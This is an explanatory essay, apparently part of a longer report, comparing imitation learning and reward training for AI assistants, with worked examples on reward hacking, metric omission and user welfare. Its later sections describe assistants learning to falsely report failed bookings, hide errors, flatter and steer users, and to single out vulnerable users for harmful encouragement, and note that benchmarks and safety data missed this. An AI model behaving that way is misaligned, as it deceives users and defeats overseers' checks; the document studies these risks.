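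Imitation limits a model's performance, though slightly less than it seems to. Christiano writes that the method he examined on Arbital, which Abbeel and Ng proposed in 2004, will never outperform the expert. But when a model imitates many operators, a developer can have it always choose its most probable action. In the booking error example, it would then admit the failure every time, because 90% of operators did. The model would do better than the average operator wherever mistakes are rarer than good work, and worse wherever most operators take the same shortcut. It still couldn't discover an approach that no operator had used.

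### Lifting the cap with many copies

Christiano responds to the cap by proposing that people use AI systems while they demonstrate. His scheme, *iterated distillation and amplification*, starts by training an assistant to imitate a person as closely as possible. The copy is no more skilful than the person, but it works faster, and the person can run many copies at once. In the *amplification* step, the person does the job with the copies' help. For example, one copy could find a time for a weekly meeting, another choose lunch for the client and a third balance the client's budget, while the person combines the results. This team is slower and more expensive than a single copy but should make better decisions. In the *distillation* step, a new assistant learns to produce the team's decisions directly. The cycle then repeats with copies of the new assistant helping the person.

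This approach follows AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go without human games. Its neural network suggested moves, a search program used those suggestions to look further ahead, and the network then learned to predict the moves the search selected. The improved network made the next search stronger.

Suppose each team consists of one person and two copies of the assistant trained in the previous round, and that the copies in the first round can do nothing. The first trained assistant then imitates one person, the second imitates three people (one person plus two helpers who each do one person's work), and the third imitates seven. After n rounds, the assistant imitates 2ⁿ − 1 people, or 1,023 after ten rounds, and nobody has to define a reward for being a good assistant.

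The calculation assumes that every copy is perfect. In practice, each round also imitates the errors of the previous one, so the scheme needs a form of distillation that reliably preserves the person's intentions. It also requires that people can split hard problems into parts that a helper can solve alone, and that a team of well-behaved copies behaves well as a whole. A flight search is easy to divide by airline, but it is less obvious how to divide the judgement that an upset customer needs a phone call instead of an email. Christiano also thinks that imitating someone is often harder than achieving the same goal in a different way.

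Some readers of the proposal accept it only in a strict form. They think it is safe for the new assistant to imitate the team's output, but not for the team to score the assistant's work and train it to raise the score, since this brings the proxy back. Another reader doubted the intermediate option of rewarding reasonable actions. An assistant might create situations in which it is easy to look good, like a villain who causes a public danger in order to be seen defeating it. One suggested fix is to reward each step by how much it improves the situation in a person's judgement, V. But over a whole session, these rewards add up to

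Σ [V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)] = V(s_T) − V(s₀)

where s₀ is the first situation and s_T the last. The starting point is fixed, so the assistant is again maximising a person's judgement of the end result, with all the weaknesses of that judgement. A defender of the scheme replied that this is acceptable over short periods, when a person can understand what the assistant is doing. A flight change fits that description better than a year of managing someone's finances.

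### The case for learning from consequences

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, draw nearly the opposite conclusion in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They argue that imitation can reproduce many human abilities competently but probably can't exceed them in important fields. They also think developers are running out of the high-quality human data that could still improve a strong model. One of their examples is AlphaProof, a mathematics program that started with about 100,000 formal proofs, most of them written by people over many years, and then generated a hundred million more by trial and error.

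Silver and Sutton's objection extends to many rewards. An expert who rates a health assistant's advice as good or bad, for example, judges it before anyone has followed it. They call this "human prejudgement" and argue that it also limits the assistant, which can't learn a better strategy if the expert fails to appreciate it. They prefer *grounded* rewards, which measure what happens afterwards. A recipe assistant learns more from someone who has eaten the cake and reports whether it tasted good than from an expert's opinion of the recipe.

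The proposed reward depends on what the user wants, rather than being a single measure for everyone. A user states a goal such as "help me learn Spanish", and a neural network turns it into a reward based on signals such as exam results. The user's satisfaction then helps adjust the network when it has chosen the wrong signals. A small amount of human feedback could thus direct a large amount of learning.

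AlphaZero and AlphaProof had a set of rules or a proof checker that was always right. For everyday use, Silver and Sutton list signals such as likes, visits, sales and profit, which follow from an assistant's actions but can rise without benefiting the user. User feedback can correct the choice of signals only for problems the user has noticed. The user in session B would report being satisfied, and this would reinforce the network's choice of signals. The cake example favours user feedback because the person eating the cake knows everything relevant within a minute.

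Christiano grants that rewarding consequences can produce better policies, and Silver and Sutton grant that one fixed signal can't represent everything a user wants. They disagree about whether a reward that people keep adjusting can stay close enough to what users want as the assistant becomes more capable than its users. No experiment with a task-completing assistant has settled this.

### Training the same agent both ways

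Experiments can settle the narrower question of which method produces a better assistant today. WebGPT, a 2021 model that OpenAI trained to answer questions using a web browser, is an early example of combining the two methods. It first learned by imitating people doing the same task, then improved through human feedback on its answers. More recent experiments start from one model and train separate versions by imitation and by reward.

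*Salesforce Koa* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes such a comparison for an assistant that works with business software. The reward came from a second language model, which judged what share of a simulated customer's questions the assistant had resolved. Answers that depended on a customer's data counted only if they were based on a successful tool call, and repeating the same tool call twice in a row reduced the reward to zero.

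| Test | Starting model | Imitation only | Reward only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated customer service (τ²-bench) | 68.6 | 70.0 | 69.4 |
| Tool use over several turns (BFCL) | 54.1 | 53.3 | 59.5 |
| Mostly single-turn business requests (CRM Bench) | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.86 |

Imitation was slightly better on two of the three tests, but rewards were better on the third. Salesforce chose rewards because its customers' tasks, like those in the third test, usually take several turns. The pattern fits the theory of compounding error, which predicts that imitation will do worst when each action affects the next. But τ²-bench also consists of long conversations, and imitation did no worse there.

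The advantage on tool use over several turns didn't last either. Salesforce then trained the model with rewards on its own kinds of task and compressed it to make it cheaper to run. The released version scored 53.5 on that test, slightly below the starting model. But it completed 87% of the 97 tasks in a test of business conversations, compared with 79% for the starting model, a difference of about eight tasks. Chen and colleagues warn that their preference for rewards may not hold for other starting models, because theirs had already been through reinforcement learning.

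*Synthesize and Reward* (2026) reports a larger gap. The team trained each of four models by imitation and by reward on the same data, then compared the two methods on three tests. Reward training did better in 11 of the 12 comparisons. On τ²-bench, imitation lowered the scores of three of the four models by 5.3, 5.4 and 14.3 points from their starting levels. The team suggests that copying the example sessions damaged skills the models already had.

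The example sessions in that experiment were synthetic, and Salesforce also used only public and synthetic data. These results therefore provide little evidence about imitating skilled operators, whose sessions contain knowledge that a model may not have. A capable model has less to gain from copying generated examples, which may be no better than its own work.

Other experiments show that imitation helps. *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It* (2026) trained two small models, with 1.5 and 1.7 billion parameters, and rewarded them only if they completed an entire interaction correctly. Training was unstable and the gains were limited. A round of imitation beforehand made training substantially more stable and improved the results. In *One Policy Is Enough* (2026), a study of chemistry tools, a short round of imitation taught the model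 the format of a tool call and roughly which tool to choose. This helped at least as much as reward training alone.

A weak model needs to start with imitation because it succeeds too rarely to learn much from rewards. Many current methods have the model attempt the same task several times and reinforce the attempts that score above the group's average. If every attempt fails, they all have the same score and the model learns nothing. A model that succeeds 1% of the time has only an 8% chance of at least one success in eight attempts (1 − 0.99⁸). If imitation raises its success rate to 20%, that chance becomes 83%. Salesforce applied rewards directly to a 120-billion-parameter model that could already do most of the tasks.

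### Why rewards can beat imitation on the same data

Rewards have an advantage partly because a booking record contains information that an operator's log doesn't, such as whether the change went through. But developers also get better results when they train a reward model on human judgements and then use it to train the assistant than when they train the assistant directly on the same judgements. This is puzzling, because the reward model can't contain more information about people's preferences than the judgements it was trained on.

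In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) proved that training a model directly on human preferences and training it through a reward model lead to the same policy under idealised conditions. The main condition is that the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of reward functions. They then compared the two methods on summarising posts, using pairs of summaries in which people had marked the better one. One version of the model learned directly from the pairs. For the other, they trained a reward model on the same pairs, had the language model write 25 new summaries of each post, and trained it on the summaries that the reward model ranked highest and lowest. Both versions started from the same model and used the same training algorithm and number of updates. The version trained with the reward model still wrote better summaries, according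 to GPT-4o.

The team tested several explanations. Nearly tripling the number of posts for which the model wrote new summaries barely helped, so the extra examples weren't the main cause. The remaining explanation is that it can be easier to recognise a good summary than to write one. A reward model much smaller than the language model picked the best of several summaries about as well as a reward model of the same size, which suggests that recognising good summaries is relatively simple. The data is then enough to train a good reward model, even if it isn't enough to train a good summarising model directly. Reinforcement learning searches only among summarising models whose output the reward model would score highly, which excludes most of the possible ones.

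Swamy and colleagues illustrate this with a maze. To recognise a good route, a model only has to learn that routes that reach the exit without passing through walls are better than the rest, but to walk the maze from examples, it has to learn the right direction at every point. Similarly, whether the flight assistant's booking matches a request depends on a few fields, while an operator makes hundreds of choices about wording, order and timing, most of which don't affect the result.

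The experiment concerned preferences between summaries, so applying it to operators' logs is an extrapolation, though the team argues that the same reasoning applies to imitation. By that reasoning, rewards should help least where judging the work is as hard as doing it. For instance, recognising the most tactful reply to a grieving customer would require most of the knowledge needed to write it. In such cases, an operator's example may be more useful than a score.

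### Keeping the assistant close to its operators

A developer who trains by imitation first and by reward afterwards can lose some of what the assistant learned from operators. A common protection is to subtract a penalty for moving away from the imitating model π₀:

expected reward − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The KL divergence measures how much the new policy's probabilities differ from the old ones, and β sets the size of the penalty. For a single decision, the best policy under this objective gives each action a probability proportional to π₀(a | s) · exp(R/β). A higher reward makes an action more likely, but its probability also depends on how likely operators were to take it.

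Suppose the reward is the user's rating, and users rate a false claim of success 1 point higher than an admission of failure. The imitating model makes the false claim 10% of the time. With the penalty's weight, β, at 1, the best policy makes it 23% of the time, and with β at 0.25, 86% of the time. The penalty limits the shift towards false claims but doesn't prevent it. It also limits the shift towards useful actions that operators rarely take. If one operator in a hundred searches a nearby airport when there are no seats, and this also raises the rating by 1 point, the share rises to only 3% with β at 1 and to 36% with β at 0.25. An action that no operator took stays close to 0% at either setting. The penalty therefore protects users only to the extent that operators' habits are better than the behaviour the reward favours.

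Developers can also combine imitation with outcome rewards. Du, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *PACT*, argue that rewards for tool-using agents are too rare and don't show which step deserved them, while imitation can tie a model too closely to one way of doing a task. In their method, the agent attempts each task without seeing the expert's solution, as it will have to after release. Training then uses the expert's solution to help evaluate the attempt and to add an imitation loss, which covers the reasoning and tool calls and fades as training goes on.

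### Copying only the operators with good outcomes

The simplest way to combine imitation with outcome rewards is to train only on the operators' successful sessions. Imitation gives everything an operator did a reward of 1, so removing the failed sessions is equivalent to using a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The model doesn't have to experiment on customers, because all the examples come from operators.

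The choice of which sessions to keep then has the same weaknesses as any other reward. An operator who handles only simple date changes may resolve 90% of cases, while a colleague who handles cancellations resolves 70%. If the developer copies only the first operator, the assistant gets no examples of cancellations and will have to handle them without having learned how. Keeping only smooth sessions similarly removes examples of operators recovering from mistakes. Liu and colleagues note that good operators rarely get into such trouble, so these examples are already scarce.

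Evidence from a real workplace suggests that an AI assistant can pass on good operators' habits. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied the gradual introduction of an AI assistant for customer-support staff, using data from 5,172 workers. The assistant raised the number of problems they resolved per hour by 15% on average. Less experienced and less skilled workers improved in both speed and quality. The most experienced and skilled became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly. The 2023 working paper put the gain for new and low-skilled workers at 34%, and described the evidence that the assistant spread the best practices of more able workers as "suggestive".

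This pattern would be expected if the assistant had learned from good operators, because its suggestions would help novices a great deal but offer the best workers little that they didn't already do. The small fall in the best workers' quality is also consistent with imitation capping performance, although distraction could explain it equally well.

The assistant in this study advised human operators, who could ignore a poor suggestion and deal with whatever happened next. An assistant working alone has nobody to stop a first mistake from leading to others, so the 15% gain does not show how well it would perform. The main measure, problems resolved per hour, also combines completion with speed and depends on what the company counted as resolved.

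*Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports a less favourable result from a field experiment at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer. An AI assistant for customer-service staff improved how they interacted with customers but not how often they resolved problems, and it disrupted the work of the top performers. Polite and fluent wording may be easier to pass on than the knowledge of how to solve a customer's problem, because the wording is visible in every message an operator sends.

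## What users want and what a metric leaves out

Developers use completion, speed, satisfaction and operators' habits as targets because they hope these lead to what users want. But "what users want" has at least five meanings, and an assistant can satisfy one while failing the others.

### Five senses of "what users want"

A hypothetical user who has to meet a client in Chicago at noon writes, "Move my Chicago flight to the earliest one on Tuesday." The best action is different for each sense of what she wants.

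| Sense | Meaning | What the assistant would do |
|---|---|---|
| Literal request | What her words say | Book the 5:40, which has a long stopover and lands at 12:30 |
| Purpose | What she hopes to achieve by asking | Book the 7:15, which flies direct and lands at 9:30 |
| Preference of the moment | What she picks on the spot | Book the 9:40, which she taps because she hates early starts, although it lands too late for the meeting |
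| Considered preference | What she would choose when informed and after reflection | Book Monday evening, which would also let her see her sister in Chicago, an idea that hasn't occurred to her tonight |
| Welfare | What is good for her | Arrange a video call instead, because she is recovering from pneumonia, though she knows the risk and would still go |

Checking the booking against her words would reward the 5:40. A rating at the end of the session would probably reward the 9:40, since she has just chosen it and hasn't yet missed the meeting.

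In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, the philosopher Iason Gabriel (2020) compares a similar list of targets and finds a problem with each. Instructions fail when the assistant takes them too literally. Intentions are better, but they can rest on false information. *Revealed preferences*, the preferences that people's behaviour suggests, are easy to collect but hard to interpret, because many different aims can explain the same choice. The user may have tapped the 9:40 because she wanted to sleep, because she disliked the stopover or because it was at the top of the list. Behaviour also provides little evidence of what people want in rare situations, such as emergencies.

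People's preferences also adapt to what they think they can get. Gabriel cites the economist Amartya Sen, who observed that people with few opportunities may come to accept deprivation. On a much smaller scale, a user whose assistant has never obtained a refund may stop asking for one and rate a voucher 5 out of 5. According to *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), a consensus is emerging that revealed preferences are not enough to align an AI system with people's values.

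### Why more use need not mean more benefit

The gap between momentary and considered preferences matters most when a developer rewards use, such as long sessions. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models this gap for online media platforms. It compares a platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips and refills it. The guest may have loved the chips, or may have hoped someone would take the bowl away.

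In the model, a user views one item after another, and two "selves" decide when to stop. The reflective self gets an average value v from each item while it stays interested, and after each item it stays interested with probability k. Viewing an item also takes time that would be worth W elsewhere. The impulsive self reacts only to the item on the screen. With probability p, it moves on to the next item, whatever the reflective self wants.

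A session therefore has two phases. The reflective self stays interested for an average of 1/(1 − k) items and gains v − W from each. After that, the user would like to leave, but the impulsive self continues for another p/(1 − p) items on average, each of which wastes time worth W. Adding the two phases gives

items viewed = 1/(1 − k) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − k) − pW/(1 − p)

A higher p increases the number of items viewed and reduces the benefit. The table uses the invented values v = 2, W = 1 and k = 0.8.

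| Chance that impulse carries the user on (p) | Items viewed | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, a visit would have a net benefit of −4. The model assumes that users can predict this, so they stay away. A platform that made its content steadily more tempting would double its use and then suddenly lose the user. Use peaks where the net benefit reaches zero, because until then the platform can make the content slightly more tempting without driving the user away.

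Longer sessions can also be a good sign. If p is 0 and k rises from 0.8 to 0.9, the user again views 10 items, but the net benefit is now 10. The platform can't use session length to distinguish this case from the one with no benefit.

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the most-used content isn't the most beneficial, it must be more tempting or hold the user's interest for longer while giving less value per item. Their example of the second is a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough. They also show that use is a good guide to benefit if no content is very tempting and all of it is about equally valuable.

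A flight assistant is less tempting than a video feed because there is nothing more to see after the booking. It is more likely to resemble the long instructional videos, since a user who needs the flight has to answer questions for as long as the assistant keeps asking them. Meta's chatbot, which people often use for companionship, is closer to the original model. Meta chose to reward hearts partly because they correlated with users coming back, but in this model a return visit shows only that the user doesn't expect to be worse off for coming, so the benefit could be close to zero.

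The researchers suggest using surveys to test whether use is a reliable measure. Surveys produce far less data than logs, so they work better as a check than as the main training target. If users report more benefit from longer sessions up to a point and less after it, the content is probably both valuable and very tempting. A developer can also ask how long users meant to stay. With p at 0.75, users would have wanted to view 5 items but viewed 8. Minimising the gap between intended and actual use would be a poor objective, because the gap is also zero for people who never visit.

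### Loss by omission

A metric can mislead by leaving out something users value, even when they have no such inner conflict. Suppose the flight assistant has ten units of effort to split between speed (s) and how well the flight suits the user (q). The user's benefit is √s + √q, so each extra unit of either adds less than the one before. The developer measures and rewards only speed.

| Speed (s) | Fit (q) | User's benefit |
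|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 4.38 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

Speed and benefit rise together at first. A developer who tested the assistant on users at this stage would find them better off and might conclude that speed was a safe target. Beyond 5 units, measured speed keeps improving but benefit falls, because users lose more from worse fit than they gain from speed.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a general version of this result. In its model, a person values several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so once they are fully used, raising one attribute means lowering another. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The reward rises with some of the attributes and doesn't depend on the rest.

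If optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute left out of the metric ends up at its floor. If one were still above its floor, the system could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise a rewarded attribute. That would increase the score, so the state wouldn't be final. In the example, fit falls to 0.

The loss in the example is limited, because the benefit never falls below 3.16. The main theorem describes when the loss can be arbitrarily large. It requires that, for any level of benefit, the achievable states that provide at least that much form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, this means that states far enough away in any direction are either unachievable or bad. Under this condition, fully optimising the reward will bring the person down to any given level of benefit, however low, if the floor for an ignored attribute is low enough. This holds whichever attributes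 the developer chose to reward, as long as the reward omits some.

The worst outcome the flight assistant could cause depends on what it is able to do. If the reward ignores cost, an assistant with the user's credit card could spend a lot of money to save a minute. A limit of $50 above the original fare would make the worst outcome less bad.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also analyse two remedies. One is to prevent the system from changing the ignored attributes, so that any increase in the reward is a real gain. But this restriction can block improvements. If fit had to stay at 7, the assistant couldn't make the useful move from 3 to 5 units of speed.

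The other remedy is to keep updating the reward to cover whatever improvement would currently benefit the person most. The developer would reward speed up to 5 units and then stop. Cursor did something similar, less formally, when it changed the reward after noticing that Composer was asking questions instead of editing. The guarantee holds only if the system wastes no resources and changes things slowly enough for the developer to keep up. The developer also has to know how much users would gain from a little more fit, which the original measure left out.

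Adding more items to the reward can cause a different problem, which *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses. Suppose a finished booking earns 20 points, each step spent on a page of search results earns 1, and each booking takes 100 steps, almost all of them away from that page. An assistant that makes bookings earns about 0.2 points per step, while one that stays on the results page earns 1. In the paper's main example, which assumes that the agent maximises its average reward over a very long run, even a small reward for an intermediate goal makes it optimal to stay there and never reach the real one. The flight assistant's developer could avoid the problem by rewarding the results page only once per request.

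### Paying for only some of the work

Economists have studied the same problem in employee pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, consider workers whose employers can measure only some of their work. For example, teachers whose pay depends on test scores may spend less time encouraging curiosity and creative thinking. Call-centre staff who hang up to shorten their average call are a similar case.

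One of their results concerns a builder who renovates a home. The owner can measure whether the builder finishes on time, but not courtesy, attention to detail or helpful advice. The model makes three assumptions:

- An hour of work costs the builder the same effort whichever duty it goes to.
- The builder is willing to work a certain number of hours without a bonus.
- The job is worthless to the owner if the unmeasured duties get no attention at all.

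On a fixed wage, the builder works those hours and doesn't mind how they are divided, so the owner can just ask for careful work. With a bonus for finishing on time, every hour spent on detail loses the builder money, so the builder spends no time on it and the job is worthless. The best contract is therefore a fixed wage, even though punctuality is valuable and measurable. More generally, the harder one duty is to measure, the weaker the bonus should be for any other duty that competes with it for the worker's attention. A stronger bonus can be right if doing one duty makes the other easier.

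Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) apply this lesson to AI in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, arguing that a developer should sometimes weaken or omit a reward for something easy to measure. For instance, strongly rewarding a self-driving car for speed could make it less cooperative towards other drivers, and cooperation is hard to reward. By the same reasoning, a developer would give the flight assistant a small penalty per minute, or none.

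The comparison depends on what a model does without a reward, because a model earns no wage and has no wish to do a good job for its own sake. If the model has already learned from operators to check the fare and read back the date, leaving speed out of the reward helps preserve those habits, but a model trained only on rewards won't have them.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that someone hired to carry boxes across a room will walk around a vase in the way, even if the contract doesn't mention vases, because law and custom fill the gaps in the contract. But a robot rewarded only for moving boxes will knock the vase over. Today's language models learn a lot about customs from text and from operators' examples, but training on a narrow reward can still make them less likely to follow those customs.

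Deployed assistants fit some of the assumptions behind these results better than others.

| Assumption | Does a deployed assistant meet it? |
|---|---|
| The reward omits something users value | Almost always |
| Improving one thing makes another worse | Not always: a later Copilot model raised both the acceptance rate and the number of retained characters |
| Training raises the reward as far as possible | Rarely: developers stop training, test new versions and often penalise large changes from the starting model |
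| The reward never changes | Often not: Cursor revised Composer's after finding problems |
| An ignored attribute can become very bad | It depends on permissions, such as whether the assistant can spend money or delete files |
| The agent does some unmeasured work without a bonus | Usually, if it first learned from good examples |

The theorems therefore predict the direction of the damage better than its size. After training on hearts, Meta's chatbot asked fewer follow-up questions, which its reward didn't directly count, but it still asked some. It might have stopped altogether if training had continued until the reward could rise no further.

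### People the user's outcome does not count

An assistant's work often affects people who never use it, but so far only the user's benefit has counted. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) explicitly limits its proposal to one agent and one user, and sets aside the question of whose preferences matter. According to *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021), alignment research has tended to focus on a single person in this way.

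Suppose a coding assistant saves a programmer 20 minutes by writing a change three times as long as necessary, and a reviewer spends an extra 30 minutes reading it. The task is complete, the programmer is pleased and the session was quick, but the team has lost 10 minutes. The assistant's developer could include the reviewer's time in the reward, if the programmer's company records it.

The employer who pays is another such person. An employee might give the assistant 5 out of 5 for booking a business-class ticket that costs the employer an extra $600. Checking the travel policy before booking would protect the employer, but the assistant shouldn't always do what employers want. For example, an employer might want to know which employees are using the assistant to look for other jobs. In customer service, the payer's interests conflict with the user's because the company saves money when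 a customer gives up.

Negotiations are harder because one side's gain is often the other's loss. If an assistant talks a seller into taking $200 off a used car, the buyer gains $200 and the seller loses $200. The assistant would have no reason to bargain if its reward counted both equally, but a reward that counted only the buyer would favour any tactic that worked, including inventing a rival offer. The developer could instead reward the buyer's gain but prohibit false statements.

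Gabriel favours an assistant that follows the user's wishes within moral limits. He cites John Stuart Mill's principle that people should be free to act as they wish unless they harm someone else. Such limits also cover malicious requests, such as one for a message meant to humiliate a colleague, even though the user might rate the result 5.

However, Gabriel warns that respect for rights may be difficult to guarantee in a system trained to maximise a reward. The gain from a lie can outweigh the penalty for lying. Suppose an invented offer always wins the $200 discount, honest bargaining wins nothing, and the developer detects one lie in ten. If a detected lie receives the penalty and no credit for the discount, honesty earns a higher average reward only when the penalty is equivalent to more than $1,800 (0.9 × 200 = 0.1 × 1,800).

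Ratings from everyone affected wouldn't settle how to weigh their interests. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that people's assessments of their own benefit can't be combined into a coherent measure of social welfare without a collective judgement about which values to pursue. A developer who weighs the reviewer's half hour and the programmer's equally is making a moral choice.

### The paternalism objection

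Many of these arguments give a developer reasons to look beyond a user's rating. One objection is that this is paternalistic. If a user says that a session went well, a developer who decides that the user wanted something else is replacing the user's judgement with their own. The developer knows far less about the user's life and may repeat the same mistake across millions of sessions. Companies also have a commercial interest in concluding that users want whatever makes the most money. Claims about what users really want are also hard to check. Gabriel notes that aligning an AI with informed preferences means applying a "corrective lens" to the preferences people show, so the target no longer comes from observation alone.

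Developers can't avoid making a judgement. Even a developer who uses raw ratings has chosen to count users' opinions at the end of the session instead of two days later, and to count only the users who leave ratings. But this doesn't justify every correction to the ratings, because a developer can still choose a reward that leaves more of the decision to users.

A better reply is that some corrections serve the user's own aims. The user in session B gave 5 out of 5 because she believed her flight was on Tuesday. Counting the session as a failure respects what she asked for, and she would agree as soon as she saw the ticket. The developer has corrected a mistaken belief about the booking without questioning what she wants.

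Corrections for impulsive choices need more evidence. Kleinberg and colleagues assume in their model that the reflective self's preferences are the person's actual ones. But people may enjoy watching one more video, and may tell a survey that they would like to watch less because that sounds respectable. The least paternalistic approach is to let users decide in advance, for example by choosing whether to receive reminders to take a break.

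The objection is most convincing when the developer puts the user's welfare above her considered preference. The user with pneumonia knows the risk and still wants to meet her client in person. The assistant can suggest a video call, but if she declines, it should book the flight, and the developer shouldn't score the booking as a failure. Some restrictions may still be justified, because fully informed people who reason well can still choose to harm themselves or others. A developer who refuses to help in such cases should defend the refusal as a limit on what the assistant will do, without claiming that the user really wanted it.

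## Gaining approval by flattery or deception

Deferring to a user's judgement makes sense only if the assistant hasn't distorted it. A rating depends on what the user believes and feels at the end of a session, and an assistant can change both without doing the task. If the rating is the reward, training reinforces whatever raised it, including flattery and false reports.

### Why a false report earns a 5

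In session D, the booking tool fails, but the assistant tells the user that the change went through, and the user gives a 5. The same message would have earned the same rating if the tool had worked, so a reward based on ratings doesn't favour a real booking over a claimed one. When the tool fails, the assistant scores higher by claiming success than by admitting the failure.

In session B the change did go through, but to the wrong day, and the assistant's message didn't mention the date. Stating the date would have exposed the mistake. A user whose date is right would probably give a 5 whether or not the message included it, but a user whose date is wrong would give a lower rating after seeing it. Confirmations that omit the date therefore get higher ratings on average, even if the assistant never intends to deceive anyone.

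Whether a false report scores well depends on how often users discover it before they rate the session. Let T be the average rating when the user believes the task is done, H the average after an honest report of failure, and L the average when the user has caught a false report. If v is the chance that the user catches it in time, a false report earns (1 − v)T + vL on average. This is more than an honest report earns whenever

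v < (T − H) / (T − L)

Session C suggests that H is 2. If T is 5 and L is 1, a false report scores higher than an honest one unless users catch more than 75% of false reports before rating. In session D, the user cannot catch the false report. The developer can lower the threshold by making honest failures more useful. If the assistant also gave the airline's phone number, and users rated that response 4, honesty would score higher once users caught more than 25% of false reports.

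### Flattery, concealment, false reports and steering

Suppose the booking tool has just failed. Each reply in the table could earn a better rating than admitting the failure.

| Tactic | Possible reply | What it affects | What a reviewer would have to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery | "Tuesday is the smart choice." | How the user feels | Whether the praise is deserved |
| Concealment | "Would you like an aisle seat?" | Whether the user learns of the failure | Whether the log contains an error that the assistant left out |
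| False report | "Your flight is now on Tuesday." | What the user believes | Whether the booking record agrees |
| Steering away | "Are you sure you want to fly in this weather?" | What the user asks for | Why the assistant mentioned the weather |

False reports are the easiest of these to detect, because software can compare the message with the booking record. Concealment is harder, because a reviewer has to notice that something is missing. Steering is harder still, because every statement may be true and a good operator would also mention a storm. If the user gives up the trip, there is no missing booking to discover later.

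A model can flatter users even when its work is excellent. Researchers use the term *sycophancy* for a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users too much. This tendency is hard to check against any record, particularly when the user has asked for advice.

### Training a model on simulated approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether a model would learn such tactics from simulated users' ratings. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with 8 billion parameters that had already been through safety training. In most of the experiment, another copy of the same model played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10.

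In each round, the team treated the top-rated sixteenth of conversations as if they had received a thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as if they had received a thumbs-down. The team then updated the model with KTO, which learns from separate good and bad examples instead of pairs. The updated model held new conversations, and the cycle continued until the ratings stopped rising. The team used four settings.

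| Setting | The user's situation | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Wants support for a harmful habit, such as gambling or theft | To encourage the habit |
| Booking assistance | Wants a flight, hotel, restaurant or event, but the booking tool fails | To hide the failure or discourage the booking |
| Action advice | Is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | To leave out the drawbacks, which made the user more likely to try it |
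| Political questions | Asks a question that reveals a political opinion | To agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

The booking setting closely resembles session D. The tool always returned an error that the user couldn't see, along with an instruction not to suggest booking after an error. Simulated users tended to give low ratings when the assistant mentioned the problem. After training, the assistant often claimed that the booking had succeeded. At other times it ignored the failed call and asked for more details, or it cast doubt on the plan, for example by asking whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

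The model had no examples of deception to copy. Its replies varied at random, and training reinforced the ones with higher ratings. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, although the original model had behaved well in almost every case outside the action-advice setting. In one of the more extreme cases, a therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem was thinking of selling medicine from her workplace to buy lottery tickets. The trained model called the plan clever and suggested how to avoid attention.

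Problematic behaviour also rose when the team trained three of Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. The effect therefore isn't limited to one model, though all of these models are much less capable than today's leading assistants.

### Singling out 2% of users

At first, every simulated user in the therapy setting rewarded encouragement of the harmful habit. Many real people would prefer an uncomfortable truth, so Williams and colleagues then mixed two kinds of user. Vulnerable users, whose profiles described them as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, still rewarded encouragement of the habit. The others were described as independent and rewarded good advice.

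Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Suppose encouragement raises a vulnerable user's rating by 2 points and lowers anyone else's by 2. A model that can identify vulnerable users raises its average rating by encouraging them, however few there are. If it couldn't tell users apart, encouraging everyone would raise the average only if more than half of them were vulnerable.

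The model could single out vulnerable users even when their profiles didn't describe them as gullible. In a follow-up with equal numbers of vulnerable and other users, the profiles differed only in favourite colour, red for vulnerable users and blue for the rest. The model learned to use this difference too, and learned the harmful behaviour faster than before. In another version, the opening messages and profiles were identical, so the model could learn about users only from how they responded. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of conversations with the others.

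Such behaviour is difficult to find by sampling. If 2% of users are vulnerable, a reviewer who reads 20 random conversations has a 67% chance of seeing none from a vulnerable user (0.98²⁰). Public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxic language did not detect the behaviour either, as the model trained with 2% vulnerable users scored the same on them as the original.

Users of a booking assistant can't see the tool's error, so the assistant could deceive any of them with the same false report, not just a gullible minority.

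### Safety data and judge models

Williams and colleagues tried two common safeguards. The first, mixing examples of safe behaviour into each round of training, had little effect on the harmful behaviour, even when such examples made up as much as 75% of the data. But it improved the model's scores on the benchmarks, so a developer who relied on those scores would have thought the model safer than it was.

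The other safeguard was a judge model, GPT-4o-mini, which removed harmful conversations before training. The team tried giving it a general instruction to look for harm, a written set of principles and a five-point harm scale. They also tried keeping the rejected conversations as bad examples instead of discarding them. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version was clearly the best.

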